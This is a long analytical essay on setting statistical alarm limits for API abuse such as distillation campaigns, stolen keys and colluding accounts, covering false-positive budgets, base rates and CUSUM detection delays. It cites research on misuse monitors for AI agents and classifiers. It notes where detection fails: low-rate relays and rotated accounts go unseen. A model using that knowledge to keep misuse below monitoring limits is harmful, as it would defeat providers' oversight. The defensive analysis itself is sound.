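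A provider could instead calculate its limits from the logarithms of usage, which follow a bell curve if usage is lognormal. That is hard to establish for the extreme values that matter when setting a limit. Wheeler fitted three standard skewed distributions to the same 250 values, and they were almost indistinguishable in the upper part of the data. Beyond a point about six standard deviations above the mean, the lognormal model predicted 1,870 cases per million, the gamma model 257 and the Weibull model 39. The largest observed value was well below that point, so the data could not show which model was right. Wheeler concludes that probabilities below one in a thousand calculated from a fitted model are fictitious.

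### A limit that assumes no particular distribution

In the 1940s, the statistician Samuel Wilks worked out a tolerance limit that doesn't require assuming a particular distribution for the data. The simplest version uses the largest past value as the limit.

Let p be the share of the population that the provider wants to cover, and let q be the unknown value that exactly this share falls below. If the limit is the largest of n past values, it covers too little only if all n values lie below q. Each value lies below q with probability p, so if the values are independent, all of them do with probability pⁿ. The limit therefore covers at least the share p with 95 percent confidence if pⁿ is at most 0.05. This requires n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln p, or roughly 3 divided by the share left uncovered.

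The calculation doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution, because it uses only whether each value falls above or below q. Minitab's *Methods and formulas for Tolerance Intervals (Normal Distribution)* gives the more general result that the share of the population covered by such a limit follows a known distribution, whatever the shape of the population.

| Share covered, with 95% confidence | Past values needed | Time to collect them as one account's daily totals |
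|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | one month |
| 99% | 299 | ten months |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | eight years |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | 82 years |
| all but 3.4 per million | about 881,000 | 2,400 years |

Other methods produce similar or larger numbers. Wheeler's more cautious formula gives 48,000 values for one in 10,000. Bounding both ends of a range also takes more data than bounding one. Entropic Thoughts' *Wilks' Tolerance Intervals* gives an example with 28 measurements of network response times. Using the smallest and largest as the limits gave only 78 percent confidence that the range covered 90 percent of values. Reaching 95 percent confidence would have taken 46 measurements.

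A limit based on a fitted distribution needs far fewer observations, but Minitab's *What is a tolerance interval?* warns that the distribution must be appropriate for the data. That condition is the one most likely to fail for API usage.

### What one month of history supports

A provider with 30 daily totals for an account can say with 95 percent confidence that at least 90 percent of the account's days will fall at or below the highest of them. On average, the share will be larger. If usage is stable and the days are independent, a new day is equally likely to take any rank among the 31, so it has at most a 1 in 31 chance of exceeding the previous 30. Using the highest total as the limit could therefore still produce about one false alarm per account per month, or about 32,000 a day across a million accounts.

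If a provider sets a million separate limits at 95 percent confidence, about 5 percent of them will cover less than the stated share. Roughly 50,000 customers would then have limits that are too low, and they would presumably trigger a disproportionate number of the alarms.

A month contains 720 hourly counts, which by the same formula would be enough to cover 99.6 percent of hours if the counts were independent. They carry much less information than 720 independent values because neighbouring hours resemble each other. Someone working at two o'clock is probably still working at three. A month of history can show that an account has left its usual range, but it can't support a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand account-days, let alone a few in a million.

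### Pooling accounts

Pooling data across accounts quickly solves the shortage. A provider with a million accounts collects more than 881,000 values in a day, and it needs fewer than 3,000 to set a limit that covers 99.9 percent of accounts.

The largest value is a poor limit for pooled data because one abusive account in the baseline could set it. If the provider has more data than the minimum, it can use a lower-ranked value. The k-th largest of n values covers the share p if at least k of them lie above q, the p-quantile, and the binomial distribution gives the probability of that. For 10,000 accounts and a share of 99.9 percent, the expected number above q is 10, and the provider can use the fifth-largest value with at least 95 percent confidence. Four abusive accounts in the baseline could then send any number of requests without pushing the limit above the busiest honest account's usage.

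Thirty days of data from 30,000 accounts give 900,000 values, but they do not meet Wilks's requirement for the 3.4-per-million limit because the values are far from independent: the same heavy users appear every day. The number of different accounts is a safer guide to how extreme a limit the data can support.

The more basic drawback is that a pooled limit doesn't account for what is normal for each customer. In the lognormal illustration, a thief could increase a median account's usage 800-fold without reaching the limit of 8,500. One compromise is to divide each account's daily usage by that account's average and pool the ratios. The provider would then learn how often honest accounts reach, say, ten times their normal usage, which it can't learn from one account's history. This assumes that each customer's usage varies in roughly the same proportions around its average.

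### Fitting only the tail

Extreme-value methods are another way to set a limit for rare events. They rely on a theorem that *Accurate and fast anomaly detection in industrial processes and IoT environments* (2024) compares to the central limit theorem. Under this theorem, for most common distributions, the amounts by which values exceed a high threshold approximately follow one family of curves, the generalized Pareto distribution. A provider can therefore fit a curve to its highest values alone.

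Nguyen, El Malki and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Static Thresholds*, describe the usual procedure, called peaks over threshold. The analyst picks a starting threshold t, such as the value that 2 percent of accounts exceed, and fits a scale σ and a shape γ to the excesses. A larger γ means a heavier tail. If N_t of the N values exceed t, the limit that a new value should exceed with probability q (here a chosen false-alarm rate) is

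t + (σ/γ) × ((qN/N_t)^(−γ) − 1).

A higher starting threshold makes the theorem's approximation more accurate but leaves fewer values to fit. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) fits the top 2 percent of values and requires at least 30 values above the threshold, which implies about 1,500 observations. That is about four years of daily totals for one account, or one day's totals from 1,500 accounts. Tail fitting therefore does not work for a single account with a month of history, because 2 percent of 30 days is less than one day.

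Even with pooled data, the limit depends heavily on γ. Suppose 400 of 20,000 accounts exceed 500 requests a day, and the provider wants a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 accounts. With σ = 300, the limit is about 15,400 requests a day if γ is 0.4 and about 9,300 if γ is 0.3. An error of 0.1 in γ would be quite ordinary with 400 excesses.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on connection requests to mobile-phone base stations, using an operator's real traffic with simulated attacks added. Their system kept accuracy, precision (the share of alarms that were correct) and recall (the share of attacks caught) above 93 percent. An alarm required both high volume and a fall in the share of connections that devices completed, and a second step separated attacks from legitimate crowds. The attacks were floods meant to overwhelm a station, so the result is encouraging for detecting high-volume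 campaigns but has little bearing on low-rate ones.

*Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (Asadi, 2026) gives better evidence on false-alarm rates. It set extreme-value limits on seven public datasets and measured the rates on held-out normal data. With a target of 1 in 1,000, the actual rate was between 0.1 and 1.6 in 1,000 on the five datasets with up to 16 measurements per case. The rate was 3.8 in 1,000 on the dataset with 36 measurements and 12.1 in 1,000 on the one with 64. A provider that combines dozens of usage measures into one anomaly score should therefore expect more false alarms than it planned for.

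Asadi did not test targets rarer than one in the number of observations, where counting past values no longer works and a fitted tail would be most useful. Wheeler's objection to extrapolation therefore still applies there, although a theorem about tails is a better reason for choosing a curve than a good fit in the middle of the data. A provider with thousands of comparable accounts can set a limit at one in 1,000 by counting, and tail fitting may reasonably extend that somewhat further. For a limit at one in a million, the provider would do better to collect more data than to extrapolate.

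## How many false alarms can a provider afford?

Whether a provider needs a limit at one in 1,000 or one in a million depends on how many accounts it tests and how many false alarms it can handle per day or week, which is its false-positive budget. Staff time is the obvious constraint. For example, if five analysts each spend five hours a day on alarms and a case takes half an hour, the team can review 50 cases a day.

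Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) start from the same constraint when they compare monitors for AI agents in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. They assume that whoever runs a monitor can tolerate only a fixed level of false positives, and they look for the monitor that catches the most harm within that limit.

### From a budget to a limit

The highest false-positive rate a provider can accept is the number of false alarms it can handle divided by the number of tests it runs. Suppose it tests a million accounts once a day and can handle 50 false alarms a day. The highest acceptable rate is then one in 20,000 per account per day. If usage follows a bell curve, this puts the upper limit about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean. Setting the limit at the conventional three standard deviations would produce about 1,350 false alarms a day.

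At a rate of one in 20,000 per day, an honest account would go almost 55 years, on average, before its first false alarm. The provider still gets 50 false alarms a day because it runs a million charts, so a long average run length on each chart doesn't guarantee a manageable workload.

If the provider tests every hour instead, it runs 24 million tests a day and the limit moves out to about 4.6 standard deviations. That is a little stricter than necessary, since an account that crosses the limit in one hour will often cross it again in the next, and an analyst can review both alarms together. The lack of data is a bigger problem. By Wilks's formula, a limit at one in 20,000 needs about 60,000 independent past values, which a provider with a million accounts has. The hourly limit needs about 1.4 million, which is more than the number of accounts.

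The provider can divide its false-alarm budget unevenly. Twenty hourly charts of total traffic, each with a realistic upper limit at three standard deviations, produce less than one false alarm a day in total, so they can keep that conventional limit and leave nearly all of the budget for individual accounts. Extra measures on each account would add many more false alarms. To test ten measures per account every day within the same budget, the provider would have to raise each limit from 3.9 to 4.4 standard deviations, which would make abuse that affected only one of the ten harder to catch.

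The budget also has to be smaller than the team's capacity, because true alarms take time too and false ones do not arrive evenly. If a product launch raised every account's usage by half a standard deviation, the 50 daily false alarms would become about 350. Even a small overload causes long delays if it lasts. If 60 alarms arrive each day and the team reviews 50, after a month 300 cases are waiting, which is six days' work. A ten-day campaign like Zhipu's could then be more than half over before anyone looked at its first alarm.

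Ranking the accounts and reviewing the 50 most extreme each day would prevent a backlog. But it would keep the team as busy on a harmless day as during an attack, and in a campaign with thousands of accounts, the 51st account is probably as suspicious as the first.

Analysts in other fields have long had too many alarms. *99% False Positives*, by Bushra Alahmadi and colleagues (2022), draws on a survey of 20 people who work in security operations centres and interviews with 21. The study is qualitative, so the figure in its title is not a measurement. Its most useful finding for API providers is that many of the alarms analysts dismiss are "benign triggers", which correctly flag unusual behaviour that turns out to have a legitimate explanation. A more accurate statistical limit wouldn't remove these alarms. To recognise them, an analyst has to know something about the customer, such as that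 it has just moved a product over from another provider.

### Why most alarms may be wrong

Even when the number of false alarms fits the budget, most of the alarms can be false. Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) describes a computer system that writes a million log records a day, 20 of them from intruders. If a detector flags all 20 but also flags one harmless record in 1,000, it raises about 1,000 false alarms a day along with the 20 correct ones. For two thirds of its alarms to be correct, it can flag at most one harmless record in 100,000.

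The same arithmetic applies to accounts. Suppose an alarm catches 20 percent of colluding accounts and flags 0.1 percent of honest ones. If 5,000 of a million accounts are colluding, the alarm flags 1,000 of them and 995 honest accounts, so about half of the flagged accounts are colluding. If only 500 are colluding, the same alarm flags 100 of them and about 1,000 honest accounts, so only 9 percent of the flagged accounts are colluding.

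With a stricter limit, a larger share of flagged accounts are colluding, but fewer colluding accounts are caught. If the usage of honest and colluding accounts follows bell curves of equal width, lowering the false-positive rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20,000 reduces the share of colluding accounts caught from 20 percent to about 5 percent. The table shows both limits, with invented numbers.

| Colluding accounts per million | False-positive rate per account per day | Colluding accounts flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Guilty share of flagged accounts |
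|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 995 | 50% |
| 500 | 0.1% | 100 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 5,000 | 0.005% | about 250 | 50 | 83% |
| 500 | 0.005% | about 25 | 50 | 33% |

Catching only 25 accounts out of 500 may be enough if the accounts share payment cards or prompts that lead an investigator to the rest. It would be much less useful against an operator who had kept the accounts separate.

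A provider doesn't know which row of the table applies to it. It can review its alarms and count how many were justified, but that reveals little about the colluding accounts that raised no alarm. To estimate their number directly, it would have to investigate accounts at random, and if 500 in a million were colluding, it would find about one for every 2,000 accounts it reviewed.

Base rates also make research results look better than they would be in practice. Pramod and colleagues avoid the F1 score because it depends on how common misuse is. The score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of harmful cases caught. One part of their benchmark has 582 harmful and 583 harmless task sequences. If a monitor caught 90 percent of the harmful cases and flagged 10 percent of the harmless ones, about 90 percent of its alarms on that set would be correct. If one case in 2,000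 were harmful, fewer than one in 200 of the same monitor's alarms would be correct.

### A rate per request is not a rate per account

Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless requests. If the errors are independent, an honest account that sends 1,000 requests has a 37 percent chance of avoiding a flag (0.999 to the power of 1,000), and so a 63 percent chance of getting at least one. Lowering that risk to 0.1 percent per account would require an error rate of about one in a million requests.

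The filter's errors are unlikely to be independent. A customer's software often sends the same instructions with every request, so if they cause the filter to misclassify one request, it will probably misclassify others. If 1,000 honest accounts send 1,000 requests each, a per-request error rate of 0.1 percent produces about 1,000 mistakes. At that same rate, the mistakes could be spread over about 630 accounts, where most customers would hardly notice them, or they could all fall on one customer, whose every request would fail.

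A provider that restricts any account with, say, three flags in a day would restrict many of its largest honest customers, because an account with 10,000 requests a day collects about ten flags by chance. The provider should compare the number of flags with the number of requests. If the errors are independent, an honest account of that size reaches 25 flags on about one day in 20,000, which matches the earlier budget. A distiller that sent as many requests and had only 5 percent of them flagged would collect about 500. A filter that is far too error-prone to justify a ban over one request can therefore provide a fairly strong test of an account, as long as somebody checks whether the flags all come from one template that the filter misclassifies.

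### The rates that providers and researchers report

The most relevant real figure is Anthropic's stated false-positive rate for a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract Claude's protected reasoning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) puts this rate below 0.1 percent. 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, adds that this is close to the rate for the safeguards that stop Claude from helping to develop biological weapons. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that its new methods, including this classifier, cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent.

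Neither article gives the unit. It is most likely the request, since the classifier evaluates requests and Anthropic uses the rate to decide which blocked requests it will charge for. In that case, the figure doesn't show what share of honest customers ever trigger a false alarm, or how many accounts were wrongly banned. The reduction in harvested data doesn't show how sensitive the classifier is either, because bans and new restrictions on access to reasoning also contributed to the reduction.

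A two-stage design can make such a low rate practical. Typically, a first stage that uses little compute screens every request, and a more careful second stage examines only the requests that the first one flags. For example, if the first stage flags 2 percent of harmless requests and the second wrongly confirms 5 percent of those, the combined false alarm rate is 0.1 percent.

A customer whose request Anthropic blocks can edit and retry it or send it to a less capable model, according to Anthropic's help pages. API customers can also set up an automatic switch to another model. If the distillation classifier blocks a request before Claude has written anything, the customer still pays for it. Anthropic resumed these charges on 24 September 2026 for categories where the false-positive rate is below 0.1 percent, and describes them as a way to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. In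 other categories, it does not charge for requests it blocks before any output. Anthropic warns in its developer documentation that the list of billed categories may change as it keeps measuring its error rates.

The charge seems a well-chosen penalty because a distiller pays for every blocked attempt, while an honest customer with the average error rate pays for an unanswered request less than once in every 1,000 requests. Anthropic also imposes stricter usage limits on customers who trigger the classifier repeatedly, and may ban their accounts.

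Researchers usually accept much higher rates. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) tested a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity to detect help with hacking. They set the alert threshold to flag at most 5 percent of harmless traces in a validation set, where a trace is the full record of an agent's session. They measured false alarms per trace because a single false flag can interrupt a harmless session.

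With that limit, the classifier caught 93.1 percent of the harmful passages in new traces and flagged 5.44 percent of the harmless traces. It flagged only 0.56 percent of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions but 5.73 percent of 750 harmless requests about cybersecurity, a rate about ten times as high. Similarly, a provider's false alarm rate could average below 0.1 percent across all customers but be much higher among, say, companies whose business is testing AI models.

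| False-positive rate | Unit | False alarms per million harmless cases | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | account per day | 50 | the budget calculated above |
| below 0.1% | probably request | fewer than 1,000 | Radar Digital, on Anthropic's classifier |
| 1% | probably conversation | 10,000 | Zhang and colleagues |
| 5% | trace | 50,000 | Alfano and colleagues |
| below 10% | trace | fewer than 100,000 | Pramod and colleagues |

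The 1 percent rate comes from *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), in which Claude assessed the safety of each conversation right after responding. At that rate, Claude flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones. Anthropic could hardly have people read 1 percent of all conversations, so the assessment includes a priority score that lets reviewers start with the worst cases.

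Researchers probably choose high false-positive rates partly because low ones are hard to measure. One of the text classifiers that Alfano and colleagues used for comparison flagged none of the 3,217 coding sessions, and they calculate that its true rate could still be as high as 0.12 percent. A provider has far more data, but it has to be sure that its test cases are harmless. If they included an undetected campaign, correct alarms would count as false positives.

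### Controlling the share of wrong alarms

A fixed limit produces about the same number of false alarms whether or not a campaign is under way. In 1995, the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg instead proposed controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false.

Their procedure first gives each account a p-value, the probability that an honest account would show usage at least as extreme. The provider sorts its m accounts from the smallest p-value to the largest and chooses q, the share of flagged accounts it will accept being false alarms. It then finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/m, and flags the first k accounts.

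If all m accounts were honest, about mt of them would have a p-value below t by chance. So when k accounts have p-values below t, honest accounts make up a share of at most about mt/k. The rule keeps that share at or below q.

With a million accounts and q at 10 percent, an account that stands out alone needs a p-value of one in ten million, which is 5.2 standard deviations above the mean on a bell curve. If 1,000 accounts stand out on the same day, each needs a p-value of only one in 10,000, or 3.7 standard deviations. The limit loosens when many accounts look unusual at once, as a provider would want during a campaign.

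On days without abuse, this procedure would raise an alarm no more than about one day in ten, while the fixed limit would raise 50 alarms every day. During a large campaign, it can exceed the budget. If it correctly flagged 3,000 accounts, it could also flag more than 300 honest ones. The provider's analysts could start with the most extreme account and work down the list until they run out of time.

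Getting accurate p-values is harder. If the provider calculates them by comparing each account with a million past values, the smallest possible p-value is about one in a million. The procedure can then never flag fewer than ten accounts at once, so it would miss a single stolen key, however heavily the thief used it. A product launch has the opposite effect. Thousands of legitimate accounts become busier together, which makes their p-values too small, and the procedure flags them as if they were a campaign. Statisticians have extended the method to tests that depend on one another, which makes the limits about 14 times stricter for a million accounts, but such corrections don't fix an outdated baseline.

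The procedure also needs a complete list, but a provider that blocks requests within seconds has to decide on each one as it arrives. Online methods solve this with a running allowance for error. In alpha-investing, which Dean Foster and Robert Stine introduced in 2008, each test uses up a little of the permitted error probability and each alarm restores some. Later methods such as LORD use a similar allowance to control the false discovery rate itself. However, the allowance shrinks during a long quiet period, so the limits are strictest when a new campaign begins.

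A provider can calculate an average run length from honest traffic alone, while the false discovery rate also depends on how many colluding accounts there are and how much they stand out. The false discovery rate is a sensible target for a daily list of a million accounts. The average run length is easier to use for a single chart of total traffic, where there is usually at most one problem to find.

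### A limit for each response

Neither a budget nor a false discovery rate accounts for what the provider does after an alarm. An honest customer may never notice an analyst's review, but a ban can stop a business from operating. A provider can derive a separate limit for each response by comparing the consequences of a false alarm with those of missed abuse.

Let P be the probability that an account is colluding, given its usage. Let C be the loss from the response if the account is honest, and B the net benefit from the response if the account is colluding. The response is worthwhile on average if P × B is greater than (1 − P) × C, that is, if the odds P/(1 − P) exceed C/B.

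By Bayes' rule, those odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The prior odds are the number of colluding accounts for each honest one, before anybody looks at usage. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observed usage is for a colluding account than for an honest one. The provider should therefore respond when the likelihood ratio exceeds C/B divided by the prior odds.

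In the table, 500 of a million accounts are colluding, so the prior odds are 1 to 1,999. The dollar amounts are invented. The last column assumes, as in the base-rate example, that usage by honest and colluding accounts follows bell curves of equal width, and that the average for colluding accounts is 2.25 standard deviations higher.

| Response | Cost if honest | Benefit if colluding | Probability of guilt needed | Likelihood ratio needed | Limit in standard deviations |
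|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review by an analyst | $20 | $400 | 5% | 100 | 3.2 |
| Identity check | $40 | $400 | 9% | 200 | 3.5 |
| Throttling (a lower rate limit) | $100 | $300 | 25% | about 670 | 4.0 |
| Ban | $4,500 | $500 | 90% | about 18,000 | 5.5 |

If colluding accounts were ten times as common, each limit would fall by about one standard deviation. So a provider that learns of an ongoing campaign, perhaps from another company, has good reason to lower its limits temporarily.

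The limit for reviews would produce roughly 750 false alarms a day, but the team can handle only 50. At these costs, the reviews would still be worth doing, since the false alarms would waste about $15,000 of work while catching some 90 colluding accounts would bring $36,000 of benefit. The provider should therefore hire more analysts. Until it has them, it must set the limit by the number of false alarms the team can handle.

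Usage alone can't justify a ban here. If honest accounts' usage followed a normal distribution, only about one in 50 million would exceed 5.5 standard deviations, and no provider has enough data to confirm such a rate. But a provider can multiply the likelihood ratios from independent pieces of evidence. Suppose an account's usage gives a ratio of 200, enough for a review or an identity check but not for throttling. If nearly all colluding accounts fail the identity check and only one honest account in 100 does, failure multiplies the usage ratio by about 100, to 20,000, which is enough for a ban. If operators could get half of their accounts through the check with bought identities, failure would multiply the usage ratio by only 50, and the provider would need further evidence.

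A short deadline weakens a check in the same way. KIberblick's *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (2026), an article on a German AI site, describes an anonymous post whose writer said that Anthropic had accused their company of distillation and given it 24 hours to prove otherwise. The writer said that the company trained no models, and suspected that the alarm came from automated tests it runs whenever it changes its AI settings. KIberblick stresses that nothing in the post is proven, and Anthropic had not commented publicly by 26 November. But the explanation is plausible, because such tests would send many similar requests in bursts. If one honest company in ten fails to answer within a day, silence can raise the odds of abuse by a factor of at most ten.

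Anthropic already matches stronger responses with lower error rates, at least in part. When it released Claude Fable 5, it called the model's safeguards "deliberately conservative" and admitted that harmless technical work sometimes triggered them. For biology and cybersecurity, these safeguards switch to an older model, which disrupts an honest customer's work relatively little. Anthropic charges for blocked requests only where it has measured a low error rate. Bans should require the strongest evidence, yet Anthropic has closed tens of thousands of accounts, often less than two hours after a campaign started, and has not published how many of those bans were wrong. For example, if it banned 30,000 accounts and 1 percent were innocent, 300 innocent customers would have lost access.

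A provider can also reduce the harm of a wrong ban by handling appeals quickly. The security researcher whom OpenAI wrongly banned waited eleven days. If honest customers could expect to regain access within hours, C would be much smaller, and the provider could reasonably ban accounts on weaker evidence.

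## How small a campaign can a control chart detect, and how soon?

A Shewhart chart of daily totals takes 44 days, on average, to detect a lasting rise of one standard deviation. CUSUM and EWMA charts, which build up evidence from day to day, detect it in about ten.

### Adding up small deviations

The CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total of how far recent points lie above the mean. The provider first converts each point to standard deviations from the baseline mean, y = (x − mean)/σ. It then updates the total C:

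Cᵢ = max(0, Cᵢ₋₁ + yᵢ − k)

An alarm goes off when C exceeds a limit, h. In harmless traffic y averages zero, so subtracting the reference value k pulls the total down, and only a run of high points can push it up. Resetting a negative total to zero prevents a quiet month from offsetting abuse in the next one. Bourazas gives the best k as half the shift the provider wants to detect. A second total with the signs reversed detects falls.

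The EWMA (exponentially weighted moving average) chart plots a running average z instead:

zᵢ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)zᵢ₋₁

Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, credit the EWMA chart to Roberts in 1959. With λ at 0.2, the newest point has a weight of 20 percent, and earlier points have weights of 16 percent, 12.8 percent, and so on. After the first few points, the limits settle at the mean plus or minus Lσ√(λ/(2 − λ)), where σ is the standard deviation of single points. If L is 2.938, the limits lie just under one σ from the mean. They can be that close because an average varies much less than single points do.

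The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* runs a CUSUM chart and an EWMA chart on 15 simulated values with a standard deviation of 5. The mean is 50 for the first seven values and about 56.5 for the last eight, a rise of 1.3 standard deviations. The CUSUM uses k = 0.5 and h = 5, and the EWMA's upper limit is about 54.9.

| Point | Value | Standard deviations from 50 | CUSUM total | EWMA |
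|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 52.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 51.0 |
| 8 | 59.8 | 1.95 | 1.59 | 52.7 |
| 9 | 59.5 | 1.89 | 2.99 | 54.1 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 1.86 | 4.35 | 55.1 (alarm) |
| 11 | 55.7 | 1.14 | 4.98 | 55.2 |
| 12 | 57.2 | 1.43 | 5.91 (alarm) | 55.6 |

A Shewhart chart would have its upper limit at 65, and none of the 15 values reaches it.

A CUSUM also gives a rough estimate of when the change began, which is the first point after the total was last at zero. An investigator could use this estimate to decide how far back to search the logs. In this run it is six points too early, because the total was last at zero at the first point and the rule therefore dates the change to the second.

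The same chapter compares average delays. The first row shows the average run length in harmless traffic, and the other rows show the average delay after a shift.

| Shift in the mean | Shewhart | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) | EWMA (λ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

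The CUSUM and EWMA charts detect small shifts faster than the Shewhart chart, even though they raise fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart is faster only on shifts of about three standard deviations or more, and according to the chapter, engineers often run it alongside a CUSUM for that reason. CUSUM and EWMA perform similarly. Both need only one stored number per account, so a provider could run either on millions of accounts.

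Starting the CUSUM total at h/2 instead of zero cuts the delay in detecting a one-standard-deviation shift from 10.4 points to 6.35. False alarms become only slightly more frequent, at one in 430 points instead of one in 465. This would suit an account just restored after a ban, which the provider has particular reason to watch closely for the next few days.

All these figures assume that each point is independent of the one before. Bourazas describes a CUSUM that should raise a false alarm every 200 points on average. If half of each point's deviation carries over to the next, it raises one every 38. Deviations in API usage surely carry over from hour to hour, so a provider that takes its limit from a textbook table will get more false alarms than the table lists.

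### The shortest possible delay

Statisticians have proved that, under certain assumptions, no other design can do better. The proof uses the log-likelihood ratio of a point, which is the logarithm of how many times more probable its value is after the change than before it. On average, this ratio is negative in harmless traffic and positive after the change. Its average after the change, D, is the information that each point carries about the change. For a shift of δ standard deviations in normally distributed data, D = δ²/2.

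The general CUSUM adds up log-likelihood ratios and resets to zero whenever the total would go negative. In harmless traffic, the probability that a total starting from zero reaches a limit b before it falls back to zero is at most e⁻ᵇ. The average wait for a false alarm is therefore at least eᵇ points, so the provider can set b to ln γ to get an average run length of at least γ. After the change, the total rises by an average of D per point, so it takes about (ln γ)/D points to reach the limit.

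In *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, Lorden (1971) judged detection methods by their worst-case delay, the longest average delay over every possible starting time and prior history. Lorden showed that when the run length γ is large, no method can have a worst-case delay much shorter than (ln γ)/D, and that the CUSUM achieves this bound. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, calls this the first optimality result for the worst-case problem. Moustakides (1986) strengthened it in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*. A slightly modified CUSUM is exactly optimal for every run length, not just very long ones, according to *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a survey by Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021).

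Because the delay grows with the logarithm of the average time between false alarms, making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 2.3/D points to the delay, which is fewer than five points for a shift of one standard deviation. Halving the shift roughly quadruples the delay, because δ is squared in δ²/2.

Both results assume that the points are independent and that their distributions before and after the change are known. A provider can estimate the distribution before the change from its baseline, but it doesn't know how much traffic the next campaign will send. If it guesses wrong, the CUSUM can still detect the campaign, but no longer as quickly as possible.

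A single example can make the method look faster than it is. Xie and colleagues plot a simulation in which a CUSUM detects a shift of 0.1 standard deviations after 60 points. For the limit used in that example, a formula by the statistician David Siegmund, included in Bourazas, gives an average delay of about 250 points and an average wait for a false alarm of about 1,000.

### A change in one account

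Suppose an account has long averaged 6 requests a day and its counts follow a Poisson distribution. The provider accepts one false alarm per 20,000 account-days, as in the earlier example of a million accounts and 50 false alarms a day. If the average rises to m, each day's count adds an average of D = m ln(m/6) − m + 6 to the log-likelihood ratio in favor of a change. The expected detection delay is then about ln(20,000)/D, or 9.9/D days.

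| Rise in usage | Information per day (D) | 9.9/D | CUSUM, closer estimate | Shewhart chart, alarm at 18 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.029 | 340 days | about 185 days | 15 years |
| 50% | 0.65 | 15 days | about 13 days | 188 days |
| 100% | 2.3 | 4 days | about 4 days | 16 days |
| Fivefold | 24 | under a day | first day | first day |

The closer estimates adapt Siegmund's formula to these counts. The simple formula is accurate for large changes but greatly overestimates the delay for a 10 percent rise, because it becomes exact only when the permitted run length is far longer than the delay. Even so, a delay of half a year is too long to be of much use. A Shewhart limit of 18 gives about one false alarm every 17,600 days, the closest any whole-number limit comes to the false-alarm budget.

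Each CUSUM in the table is tuned to the rise in its own row. For a Poisson count, Bourazas gives the reference value as the difference between the two means divided by the difference between their logarithms. For a rise from 6 to 9 requests a day, this is 3/0.405, or 7.4, and the alarm limit is roughly 20. A day with 9 requests adds 1.6 to the total, so an account that averages 9 takes about 13 days to reach the limit. A fivefold rise would usually reach it within two days. But if the average rises only 10 percent, to 6.6, the total tends to fall by 0.8 a day and keeps returning to zero. To detect both 10 percent and 50 percent rises quickly, a provider would need two charts per account and would have to divide the false alarms it can tolerate between them.

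Detection will probably take longer on real accounts, since people send requests in bursts. *Nearly Optimal Change-Point Detection with an Application to Cybersecurity* (Polunchenko, Tartakovsky and Mukhopadhyay, 2012) studies a model that allows for this, in which the variance is a fixed multiple of the mean. If that multiple were 4, each day would provide about a quarter of the information, and the 50 percent rise would take around six weeks to detect. For the account that sends 30 requests every fifth day and none in between, the multiple is 24, and detection would take months.

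No provider appears to have published how long fraudulent accounts survive, but documented cases give some idea. In a case Anthropic described, criminals used a stolen AI key for roughly three weeks. A CUSUM would have had a fair chance of detecting a 50 percent rise in that time, but almost no chance of detecting a 10 percent rise. Zhipu's alleged operation lasted ten days and rotated its accounts. Anthropic has often closed accounts within two hours of a campaign's start, so it must have had evidence that arrived sooner than a daily count.

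An account opened for a campaign has no history of honest use to compare it with. The provider could use the average for similar accounts instead, but a chart that accumulates evidence would eventually flag nearly every customer whose usage is well above that average. If the average is 6 requests a day, an honest customer who steadily sends 9 will trigger the alarm after about 13 days. The relay accounts that sent about 6 requests a day might never trigger it.

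### A change in the total

Suppose a provider handles 100 million requests a day and the total normally varies with a standard deviation of 2 percent, or 2 million requests. A campaign that sends 3 million requests a day, about as many as Alibaba's at its alleged peak, raises the total by 1.5 standard deviations. If the provider accepts one false alarm a year, a CUSUM would detect the campaign after about 4.5 days on average. A Shewhart chart with the same false-alarm rate would take about 10 days.

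A relay that sends 30,000 requests a day, like the one Anthropic attributed to Moonshot, raises the total by 0.015 standard deviations. A CUSUM designed for exactly this shift would raise its first alarm after about 300 days, compared with 365 days if there were no relay. An analyst would therefore have almost no reason to think the alarm was real.

A larger provider would be no better at detecting a campaign that makes up the same share of its traffic. Independent variation between accounts already averages out in a total this large, and the remaining variation comes from influences that accounts share, such as holidays. The standard deviation therefore stays at 2 percent of traffic however many customers the provider has, and a campaign's size in standard deviations is its share of traffic divided by 2 percent.

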